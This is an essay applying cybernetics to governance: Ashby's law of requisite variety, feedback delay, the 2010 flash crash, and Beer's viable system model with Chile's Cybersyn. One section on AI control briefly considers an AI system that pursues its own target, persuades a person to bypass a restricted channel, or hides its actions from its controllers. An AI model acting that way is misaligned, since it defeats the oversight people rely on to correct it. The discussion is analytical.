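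Gilens and Page replied that people can get what they want without having influence, which they called "democracy by coincidence." If a house has two thermostats and only one is connected to the boiler, the person using the disconnected one will be comfortable and suspect nothing as long as both have the same setting. This is a good reply to the 90% figure but a weaker one to the 185 disagreements, where a lack of influence should be visible and the middle class still won nearly half the time. That simple count, however, gives a trivial proposal the same weight as a major tax cut and leaves out anything that never became a polling question. The data fit a moderate advantage for the affluent better than they fit a middle class with no influence.

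Both sides' figures also show how often policy stays the same. Gilens and Page found that when four-fifths of the whole public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

### Opinion on AI regulation

American opinion in 2025 strongly favored regulating AI. In a Pew Research Center report published that April, 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Subtracting the second figure from the first, as Wlezien does for spending preferences, gives net support of +37. In a Gallup survey the same spring, 80% of respondents, including majorities in both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development.

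Federal policy moved the other way that year. In January President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Other parts of government acted more in line with the polls. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a measure that would have blocked state AI regulation, and in September California adopted a safety law for developers of the most advanced models. The record is mixed, and one year is too short to estimate b.

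The thermostatic model predicts that looser federal rules will raise demand for regulation, provided people notice them. They may not notice quickly, because AI regulation has no equivalent of the defence budget, a figure that newspapers can report each year. And as long as supporters of both parties want rules, people can infer little about the direction of policy from the president's party. This makes AI more like the issues on which Coggins and colleagues found no thermostatic response. For public opinion to affect policy, politicians must also expect to lose some votes if they ignore a majority. Even if four in five people favour AI safety rules, few of them may be willing to change their vote over the issue.

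## How much variety a controller needs

A government can learn from opinion polls that people want stricter rules for AI, but not which rules would work. To act on the polls, it needs enough different responses for the variety of problems it will meet. Ashby (1956) worked out the smallest number that could be enough in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*.

### Ashby's table game

Ashby treated control as a game. A disturbance comes first, the controller sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response. The controller tries to get the same acceptable outcome every time.

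Suppose a reservoir operator wants the same water level every morning. Overnight rain raises the water by 1 to 9 cm, and the operator can release 0, 1 or 2 cm. The table gives the net rise, with the operator's best choices in bold.

| Rain adds | Release 0 | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
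| 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| 7 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | **7** | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | **7** |

Three levels remain, and no strategy can leave fewer. With a fixed release, different rainfalls produce different levels, so no level repeats within a column. Each level therefore appears at most three times in the table, once per column, and can cover at most three of the nine rainfalls. Covering all nine takes at least three levels. In general, with r disturbances, c responses and no repeats within a column, at least r/c outcomes remain. An operator who always releases the same amount gets nine levels, and keeping the water at a single level takes nine different releases.

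The result is a minimum, and even the best available strategy may leave more outcomes than that. Ashby's own table also has nine rows and three columns, with letters for outcomes, but its best strategy leaves five outcomes because two rows share no letter with any other row.

Variety is easier to handle in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a system with N equally likely states has a variety of log₂ N bits, and the division becomes a subtraction:

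V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

In this law, called the law of requisite variety, O stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances and R for the controller's responses. Nine possible rainfalls have 3.17 bits of variety and three possible releases have 1.58, so the outcomes must have at least 1.58 bits, or three water levels.

Ashby noticed only after finding the law of requisite variety that it matched a theorem about telephone lines and telegraphs, as he recalled in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958). Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had proved that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel can carry. If disturbances are the noise and a constant outcome is the message, the two results coincide, so a controller's capacity to control disturbances cannot exceed its capacity to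 carry information.

An exercise in Ashby's book applies this to a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters of intelligence a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million bits the enemy can produce. Even perfect intelligence would not be enough, because the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

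Ashby drew the same conclusion about dictators. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, amounted by this law to one man's power and no more, though he added that the future would have to test whether this was true. The limit is fair when applied to what a dictator can personally observe and decide, but dictators rule through officials, who add variety of their own and use it to make decisions the dictator never hears about.

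### Buffers and knowledge

The reservoir operator needs fewer responses if something passive absorbs part of the disturbance. Suppose a marsh upstream evens out the rain, so that the reservoir rises by only 1, 2 or 3 cm. The operator then needs only three different releases to hold a single level.

Ashby's book already subtracts a term for such buffering. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits the systems theorist Arvid Aulin with extending the law to cover how well the controller knows which response to use, and gives the result as:

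H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H is variety measured as an average, weighted by how likely each state is. E is the set of outcomes, and K is the variety that buffers absorb, which is 1.58 bits for the marsh. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the controller's response that remains once the disturbance is known.

Suppose an office faces eight equally common problems and has eight procedures, 3 bits of each, and no buffers. If the staff always use the right procedure, H(R|D) is zero and every case can end the same way. If they toss a coin between two procedures for each problem, H(R|D) is 1 bit and at least 1 bit of variation remains in the results. If they pick among all eight at random, H(R|D) is 3 bits, and eight procedures control the results no better than one would. Learning which procedure fits each problem can also be hard. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out in *An Introduction to Complex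 Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) that ten disturbances can be paired with ten responses in 3,628,800 ways.

A controller can sometimes succeed with less variety than the thing it controls, although many people state the law more strongly, as a rule that it must have at least as much. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and escapes many different poisons. Greater variety also doesn't guarantee control, since the staff who choose at random have plenty of variety and no control. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* therefore overstates the law by presenting greater variety as both necessary and sufficient for control.

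### How a tax office copes

A controller with too little variety can reduce the variety that reaches it (attenuation) or increase the variety of its own responses (amplification). Berrisford (2019) notes in *Ashby's law of requisite variety* that both were major themes for Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management.

Income tax systems use both attenuation and amplification. No two households have the same finances, and a tax office could not study them all. The tax return attenuates this variety by reducing each household to answers in boxes. Ten yes-or-no boxes can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of household, and rules that treat many of those kinds alike reduce the number further. The office amplifies its own variety with software that checks returns, employers who deduct tax from wages, and tribunals that hear unusual cases.

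Attenuation goes wrong when it throws away a difference that matters. From 1696 to 1851 England taxed houses by their number of windows, because windows were much easier to count than the owner's wealth was to assess. Owners bricked up windows to pay less, so the count became a worse guide to wealth and the people inside lost daylight. The weakness of amplification is that whoever supplies the extra variety also needs controlling. An employer who deducts tax from wages and keeps the money makes the tax office's job harder.

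### What the "good regulator" theorem proves

Aulin's formula doesn't explain how a controller knows the right response. Many people think Conant and Ashby (1970) settled this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a title that has become a slogan ("regulator" means controller). Chin and colleagues, for example, cite the paper when they argue that a decision-maker needs a good model of its surroundings.

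The theorem shows only that the simplest of the best regulators is a model of the system. The best regulators are those that make the outcome as predictable as possible, and a regulator is a model if it always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. The proof starts with one of the best regulators. If it sometimes responded to the same state in different ways, with different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by using one of those responses more often, so it would not be one of the best. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the rest without making the outcome less predictable. This leaves the simplest of the best regulators, whose response depends only on the state.

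Conant and Ashby acknowledged that regulators that are not models may be just as successful, though they called these unnecessarily complex. The word "every" in their title is therefore wrong by their own account.

"Model" also has a weak meaning in the good regulator theorem. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator. It also counts as a model of where the hole is, because any function counts, even a constant one. "Good" has a similarly weak meaning. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* mentions a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C), which counts as good because the temperature hardly varies.

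Virgo, Biehl and colleagues repaired the theorem with a more sensible definition of success in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. They proved that an observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, and that the agent updates these beliefs consistently as it senses more. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's interpretation as well as on the agent.

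None of this shows that a government needs an explicit model of society, but Aulin's formula gives a better reason for wanting one. An office can learn the right response to a common problem by trial and error, without understanding why it works. It has no such experience with a new problem, so a model that predicts the effects of each response may be the only way to choose well the first time.

### Enough variety at the wrong scale

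*A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity and the Multi-Scale Law of Requisite Variety* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2025) uses the example of two people who cannot coordinate to show why total variety can mislead. They may be able to move chairs around a room in hundreds of ways and still be unable to move a couch. The paper therefore measures variety separately at each scale, where the scale of a behaviour is the number of parts that act together in it. A system can match its environment only if it has at least as much variety as the environment at every scale. That is, C_X(n) ≥ C_Y(n) for every n, where C_X(n) is the system's variety at scale n and C_Y(n) the environment's. As in Ashby's law, this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

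Their measure also obeys a sum rule. The variety at all scales adds up to the total variety of the individual parts, so if the parts stay the same, a system can gain variety at large scales only by losing some at small ones. Suppose ten cities can each admit or ban a certain company.

| How the cities decide | Possible combinations | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at scale 5 | Bits at scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
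| Each on its own | 1,024 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two leagues of five | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All ten together | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 10 bits over all ten scales. Cities that decide separately have far more variety in total, which is useful if the company suits some places and harms others. But if the company can escape any single city's rules by moving next door, all ten cities need to respond together, and cities that decide separately have no variety at that scale.

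The opposite mismatch also occurs, as when a single national school policy can't fit towns with different needs. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom used Ashby's law to defend overlapping local authorities. As Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe it, the eurozone may have both problems at once. Its members mostly set their own taxes and spending, which can do little for the zone as a whole, while monetary policy must be the same for every country. The eurozone is therefore badly equipped to lower interest rates for one country in a slump, or to spend jointly when the whole zone is in one.

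Their diagnosis of the eurozone relies on rough comparisons, and they say they did not calculate precise profiles for any of their examples. For years the mathematics did not fully support such uses, because under an earlier definition, adding parts to a system could lower its measured variety at large scales. A system that coped well could therefore appear to have too little variety. The 2025 definition corrects this. Its figures still depend on how the analyst divides the system into parts, but any division gives a valid test if the analyst divides the environment in the same way.

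One remedy for too little large-scale variety is to put somebody in charge of the whole. According to Joslyn's *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (1993), Aulin thought more hierarchy could partly make up for weak controllers. But Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that decisions involving the entire organisation can be no more complex than the people at the top can handle, which is how they explain the failure of command economies. A central authority therefore works best when it takes only the decisions that need everyone to act together.

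### Who counts the states

All these results require somebody to decide what counts as a different state. In Berrisford's example, a lake has a different variety for someone managing its water level than for someone managing the balance of its species. A light bulb in its socket has two states, but a heap of parts for making one has a great many. The mathematics doesn't settle the choice either. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, list six ways to measure information and note that the choice of measure affects what one can say about a system's structure.

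A clear goal removes much of the analyst's freedom in counting states. A thermostat might have a dial with a hundred marks, but for control it faces two states, too cold and warm enough, because it can only turn the heat on or off. States that need the same response count as one. However, the analyst must then know which states need the same response, and often finds out only when something goes wrong. If an agency's failure is the only evidence that it lacked requisite variety, the law of requisite variety doesn't explain the failure.

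In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) called the law a limited tautology and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth could overlook good options. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and follows from how a table can be arranged. Tautologies can still be useful. No experiment could refute the arithmetic of a household budget, but we can use it to rule out impossible spending plans.

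Researchers can test whether organisations with more varied responses do better in more varied surroundings. The best-known such study is *Organization and Environment* (1967), in which Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared ten American firms that made plastics, packaged food or containers. In plastics, where markets and technology changed fastest, the successful firms had departments that differed more from one another, and they also coordinated those departments well. Successful container firms, whose business was steadier, had departments that were more alike. These findings fit Ashby's law, and the multi-scale version even better, but the sample is small and differences between departments are only a rough proxy for the number of responses. A direct test would have to count the possible states of both the organisation and its surroundings, and Berrisford thinks a large business has too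 many variables for its variety to be calculated.

### Does AI have too much variety to control?

Some writers on AI safety conclude from Ashby's law that people cannot control advanced AI. They treat people as the controller and the AI system as the source of disturbances. They argue that the system can do more things than people can respond to, so some of its effects must escape control, and more will escape as AI becomes more capable.

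Only disturbances that would change a protected outcome, and that need different responses, count towards V(D). If all variety counted, this argument would also prove that nobody can control a boiler, because the molecules in the steam can move in more ways than anyone could list. A valve can keep the pressure safe because nearly all of that variety averages out before it affects anything people care about. Similarly, an AI system that can write a billion different poems adds nothing to the variety facing a hospital's power supply.

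People can also limit the variety of actions available to a system. A system that writes 100-word messages with a vocabulary of 10,000 words can produce 10⁴⁰⁰ different messages, so each message can carry up to about 1,329 bits. If the system's only connection to the reservoir is a switch that opens or closes a gate, each decision passes on at most 1 bit. However, a system that can only work a switch isn't much use for anything else. The restriction also fails if the system has another route to the reservoir, for instance if it can message an engineer and persuade her to open a second gate.

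People also don't have to supply all the variety themselves. Ashby showed that someone with a perfect controller has complete control of the outcome by choosing the target. A person who sets a thermostat to 20 °C supplies a few bits, and the device compensates for the weather. In a passage quoted by Berrisford, Ashby asked whether people could use their present powers to build a controller "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. Similarly, people could use some AI systems to control others. But Ashby assumed that the controller obeys whoever sets the target. If the controlling AI system pursues a different target, its extra variety makes matters worse, and the law of requisite variety does not account for that danger.

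The law of requisite variety means that skill cannot make up for having too few responses. If AI-driven fraud against a bank comes in nine forms that need nine different defences, and the bank has three defences and no buffer, it cannot protect its customers equally well against all nine. It can develop more defences, block some kinds of fraud at the source, or add a buffer such as a delay on large transfers.

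A capable AI system could also defeat its controllers without having more variety than they do. In Ashby's game, the controller sees each disturbance before responding. If an AI system hides what it is doing, its controllers still have all their responses but no longer know which one to use, like the office staff who pick procedures at random.

Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do, and argue that only effective variety counts towards control. A government may have the legal power to shut down a data centre, but if hospitals and banks depend on the centre so heavily that no minister would ever give the order, that power adds nothing to the government's effective variety.

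## How delay limits control

Even the right response can fail if it comes too late. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people may act too slowly to keep effective control of machines. His example was a driver whose car hits a wall before she can react to what she sees.

Wiener thought people might take even longer to understand a machine than to react to it. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs of the time could beat the people who wrote them. He accepted that people might in principle understand any machine they build, but this could take years, so their criticism might have no effect "until long after it is relevant". An off switch does not solve the problem, because people also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but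 cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs.

In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output until its unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He fails because news of the unsold bottles reaches him too slowly, even though nothing in the factory has to happen faster than a person can think. Chin and colleagues count too little reaction time as a kind of insufficient variety, which makes sense because a response that cannot arrive in time is not really available.

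### Why late corrections cause swings

Suppose a woman in a shower finds the water 8 degrees too cold. Every ten seconds she checks the temperature and turns the tap just enough to correct the full error. If each turn takes effect before her next check, the first one fixes the temperature. With a longer pipe, she checks once more before each turn takes effect.

| Seconds | Water she feels | Her turn of the tap | New tap setting |
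|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | +8 | 0 |
| 10 | −8 | +8 | +8 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| 30 | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| 40 | +8 | −8 | −8 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 60 | −8 | +8 | 0 |

At 10 seconds she still feels the old water, so she corrects the same error again. The cycle repeats every minute forever. If she turned the tap only half as far each time, the settings would run −4, 0, +2, +2, +1, 0, −0.5, and the swings would die out. If she kept making full turns and the pipe added another 10 seconds of delay, the settings would run 0, +8, +16, +16, +8, −8, −24, −32, and each swing would be larger than the last.

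The longer the lag, the more gently a controller has to act. A government overcorrects if it keeps adding medical school places because hospitals are short of doctors, but ignores the thousands of students already in training.

### How fast a problem can grow before feedback fails

The shower stays at the wrong temperature until someone turns the tap, but many problems grow while people wait. A gentle correction may then be too weak to catch up. Let x be the deviation from the reference value, p the rate at which it grows by itself, k the gain and T the lag:

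dx/dt = p x(t) − k x(t − T)

The last term is a correction in proportion to the deviation as it was a time T ago. A controller of this kind can bring x back to zero only if

pT < 1

The gain must be larger than p, or the problem outgrows the correction. It must also stay below a ceiling, or the corrections cause growing swings, as in the shower. That ceiling is p/cos θ, where θ is the angle between 0 and π/2 that satisfies (tan θ)/θ = 1/(pT). A longer lag lowers the ceiling. If pT is 1 or more, no gain works, because tan θ is larger than θ for every such angle and the equation has no solution.

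In plainer terms, the lag must be shorter than the time in which the uncorrected problem would grow about 2.7-fold.

Two growth rates from *Data Insights*, a series by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, can illustrate the condition. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of how well different chips run AI models, and estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This figure covers new chips, not all the chips in use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that quarterly sales, measured in computing power, grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and that any further slowing since 2024 is not statistically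 significant.

| Growth per year | p (natural logarithm of growth) | Longest workable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 13.1 months |
| 4.6-fold | 1.53 | 7.9 months |
| 6-fold | 1.79 | 6.7 months |

A controller needs a lag well below these limits to have any room for error. At 4.6-fold growth and a lag of three months, the gain can be up to 3.5 times the minimum before the swings start to grow. With a lag of six months, it can be only about 1.5 times the minimum, and a government rarely knows the effect of a new rule that precisely in advance.

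This example only illustrates the formula. Growth in computing is not itself a harm, and the harms AI causes may grow more slowly or faster than computing, or stop growing without intervention. The formula also assumes a controller that responds only to its latest reading, so prediction can relax the limit.

### How much information feedback must carry

Feedback must carry enough information as well as arrive promptly. Control theorists proved the data-rate theorem around 2000. If a deviation grows by a factor of *a* at each step, where *a* is greater than 1, the theorem shows that the feedback must carry more than log₂ *a* bits per step to keep the deviation within bounds. If the deviation doubles at each step, the feedback must carry more than one bit per step.

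Suppose health officials know how far infections are from their target only to within a range of 1,000. The deviation doubles every week, so a week later the range is 2,000. A one-bit report, which shows only whether the true figure is in the upper or lower half, brings the range back to 1,000. But if new disturbances add 100 to the range each week before the report, the range after each report is 1,050, then 1,100, then 1,150, and keeps growing. With a two-bit report, officials learn which quarter the figure is in, and the range shrinks to 525, 288 and 169, and eventually approaches 50. This uncertainty limits how well officials can control infections, because they cannot correct a deviation more precisely than they know it.

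The theorem applies the reasoning behind Ashby's law to problems that grow. Controlling a single quantity that grows 4.6-fold a year requires about 2.2 bits of information a year. That is more than voters can supply by choosing between two parties every four years, but much less than the 12 bits a year that a monthly yes-or-no report can supply. When one number describes the problem, the lag is usually the harder limit to meet. But the requirements of separate problems add up, so a thousand independent harms that each double every year need more than a thousand bits a year, with more than one bit for each harm.

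### The flash crash of 2010

By 2010, programs that trade within thousandths of a second did much of the trading on American financial markets. On 6 May that year, share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company's program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

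High-frequency trading firms, which hold what they buy only briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. From the start of 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell about 3%. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency firms traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, and a program that sells a fixed share of volume sells more when volume rises.

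At 2:45:28 software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' programs had automatically stopped trading when prices moved sharply, and with few buyers left, some sales went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, by 2:47. By 3:00 most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

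The exchange's pause helped because it stopped everyone at once. According to CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, those five seconds gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. The trading firms' own pauses hurt, because each one removed a possible buyer while others were still selling. An automatic safeguard that protects one firm can therefore make a crash worse for everyone else.

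The investigation took far longer than the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the two federal agencies that oversee these markets, released preliminary findings after twelve days (SEC, 2010). Their full report followed on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, and an advisory committee issued recommendations in February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. David Leinweber, who directed a centre for financial technology at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, called it unacceptable to spend nearly five months analysing five minutes of data.

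Even then, people disagreed about the cause. The full report gave the large sale a central role, but the exchange replied that the seller had accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who classified more than 15,000 trading accounts, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but researchers who reconstructed the market's orders millisecond by millisecond had already found it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

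Wiener was right that understanding can come long after the event. But the pause worked before anyone understood the crash, so people can sometimes control something they can't yet explain, though they must already have chosen a limit that happens to suit the problem.

### Circuit breakers since the crash

Officials introduced new limits before the investigation ended. On 11 June 2010 exchanges began to test circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically after a large price change. These halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes. By 16 June they covered 404 companies. That day, three erroneous trades made the Washington Post Company's share price jump and triggered the first halt. Later rules require each share to trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*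 (2020) explains.

Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* traces circuit breakers for the whole market to the crash of October 1987 and dates their current form to 2013. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the flash crash did not reach.

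The advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee worried five seconds might be too short after major news. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading four times, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Share prices still kept falling until 23 March. A halt can interrupt traders who are reacting to one another, but any real reason to sell remains when trading resumes.

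Halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of those shares. Trading halts contributed, because traders could not reliably compare a fund's price with the value of its shares while trading in some of those shares was paused.

Some price movements end before any person could respond. In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011 that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They counted a fall as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times in a row and dropped by more than 0.8%. These events were much more common at durations too short for people to react, and the team suggested that at such speeds the market becomes a contest among machines.

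Other research suggests a smaller role for fast machines. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon had already attributed about two-thirds of similar events to a type of order that trades on one exchange without first checking for better prices elsewhere. In 2018 Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused extreme price movements. These traders usually dampened sharp moves in a single share by taking the other side of the trade, but they added to the pressure when several shares moved sharply at once. They are therefore least reliable when buyers or sellers are needed across the whole market, which fits what happened in 2010.

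### Ways to cope with delay

Acting faster helps little unless it shortens the longest part of the lag. Suppose an agency takes two months to notice a harm, eight to decide what to do and two to enforce its decision. If the harm grows 4.6-fold a year, twelve months is too long. Monitoring that detected the harm at once would still leave a lag of ten months. Also halving the decision time would cut it to six, just within the limit. Better monitoring can itself take years to build. In 2012 the SEC launched a project to create a single record of trading across American markets, and the project was still facing delays in 2015.

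Prediction, which Deutsch called lead, can make up for a lag that nobody can shorten. The woman in the shower could remember that her first turn of the tap is still on its way through the pipe. In theory, a controller that knows exactly how a problem grows and keeps track of its own earlier actions can cope with any lag. In practice, whatever it fails to foresee keeps growing until the next correction takes effect. At 4.6-fold yearly growth, an unforeseen deviation would grow more than sevenfold during a 16-month lag. Officials can also misjudge the growth rate. If they plan a year ahead for 2.5-fold growth and growth is really 4.6-fold, they will have prepared for little more than half of what arrives.

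People can also decide on limits in advance and let machines apply them, as exchanges do with circuit breakers. They can then spend years debating where to set a limit, because the only delay that matters is the time between crossing it and stopping. But somebody has to choose the right measurement and threshold beforehand. The flash crash did not trigger the 10% threshold, while a few mistaken trades triggered the single-share breaker for the Washington Post Company. Markets also have a price that everyone can see, whereas many harms from AI have no comparable number to trigger a halt. Wiener advised people to make quite sure that a machine they can't interrupt in time has the purpose they really want, and this advice also applies to automatic limits.

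Slowing the process itself gives every other part of the loop more time. If growth fell from 4.6-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the longest workable lag would rise from about eight months to thirteen. An institution that needs two years to respond could keep up only with growth below about 1.65-fold a year. Slowing down also delays benefits, and a company that slows its own work may lose customers to competitors that don't. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but slowing a whole industry usually takes an agreement among its members or an authority that can bind all of them.

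## The viable system model and Chile's Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, had been production controller of a steelworks, where he found that simple controls could not cope with everything that went wrong. Ashby's law explained why, but not how a manager should arrange an organisation. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) recalls spending 30 years on that question. He called a system viable if it is "capable of independent existence". He concluded that every viable system, whether a body, a firm or a state, needs the same five functions, and that these five are enough.

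### Five functions

Beer numbered the functions 1 to 5 and treated audit as part of the third. The table applies the definitions in Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), *A Test of the Viable System Model*, to an invented ambulance service with 20 stations and 1,000 emergency calls a day.

| Function | In the ambulance service | How it attenuates variety | How it amplifies variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operations | Stations and their crews | Crews settle most problems themselves, so managers never hear of them | Crews turn one treatment rule into a different response for each patient |
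| 2. Coordination | Dispatch desk and shared rota | A standing rule on who covers a gap prevents disputes | Each station can call on its neighbours' spare ambulances |
| 3. Present management | Operations director | Weekly summaries replace reports of single calls | The director can move staff and vehicles between stations |
| 3*. Audit | A doctor who listens to recorded calls | A sample stands in for all the calls | The doctor notices details that the summaries leave out |
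| 4. Adaptation to the future | Planning team | The team picks out the few trends that matter | It develops new options, such as treatment by video |
| 5. Identity and policy | The board | The board rules out work that is not the service's job | It can approve a new kind of work |

Suppose each station sends the operations director two figures a week, its number of calls and its average response time. The director can read the resulting forty figures, which summarize 7,000 calls. But a station could improve its average by sending a paramedic on a motorbike to patients who need a stretcher. The doctor who listens to recordings would notice this, which is why Beer wanted managers to have a way of checking the summaries they rely on.

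Orders going down the organisation have the opposite problem, because a few words from the director must produce suitable action in thousands of different cases. Beer contrasted a map reference, which is short but leads to one exact place, with an order to cut all costs by 10%, which doesn't help a station decide what to cut.

The functions also have to balance. Beer held that present management and adaptation should have equal variety, and that the board should deal with whatever the two cannot settle between them. If the planning team is weak, the current crisis always takes priority. Board members have often come up through operations, and Beer observed that when something goes wrong they tend to return to the kind of problem they know and stay there. He compared such an organisation to a cat without a working brain, which kicks when prodded but cannot plan.

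### The same structure at every level

Each ambulance station also needs all five functions. It has crews, a shift rota, a station manager who checks the crews' work, somebody who tries out new equipment, and a shared idea of what the station is for. The ambulance service is one operational unit of the health service, which is one unit of the state. Beer called this nesting "recursion". It is meant to let people solve problems at the lowest level that has enough variety to deal with them, so that each level passes up only what it cannot handle.

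Passing problems up one level at a time can be too slow. Beer therefore added alarm signals, which he called algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. For example, if an ambulance waits more than two hours outside a full hospital, an alarm could go straight to the board. The alarm carries perhaps one bit of information, but no manager along the way can delay it or tone it down. Alarms have to be rare, because a board that received 50 a day would soon ask somebody to summarise them, and that person could then delay them or tone them down.

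### Building Cybersyn

Beer's largest attempt to apply the model was in Chile, where President Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was nationalising firms faster than it could learn to manage them. By the end of 1971, the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, adapted from a 2011 history of the project, begins with a letter that Beer received in July 1971 from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, CORFO. Flores wanted advice on applying cybernetics to the nationalised economy. Beer arrived in Chile that November.

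The project had four parts.

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet, a telex network | To carry messages and data between firms and Santiago | The government used it regularly |
| Cyberstride, statistical software | To pick out unusual production figures | It produced its first results in March 1972, but the government never used it regularly |
| CHECO, an economic simulator | To try out policies before adopting them | It remained an experiment |
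| Operations room | To display the data to people making decisions | The team finished a prototype in December 1972 but never put it into operation |

Chile's national computer centre could spare time on only one mainframe, so Beer proposed connecting the firms to it by telex, a system for sending typed messages between machines. The state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage. Medina (2006) notes in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* that Beer's early reports described real-time control, but each firm sent data only once a day, and the team was frustrated at having to keep reminding managers to do even that.

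Engineers visited factories, talked to workers and managers, drew a flow chart of production and chose about five variables to monitor in each plant. They also tracked the share of workers absent each day as a measure of "social unease". Cyberstride compared new figures with its forecasts and estimated whether an odd figure was a one-off, a lasting jump or the start of a trend.

The usefulness of such a filter depends on its thresholds. The team planned to connect 30 firms by August 1972 and more than a hundred by May 1973. A hundred firms with five variables each would send 500 figures a day. If ordinary variation followed a bell curve, software that flagged every figure more than two standard deviations from its forecast would raise about 23 false alarms a day. A limit of three standard deviations would cut that to one or two, but the software would miss more real problems.

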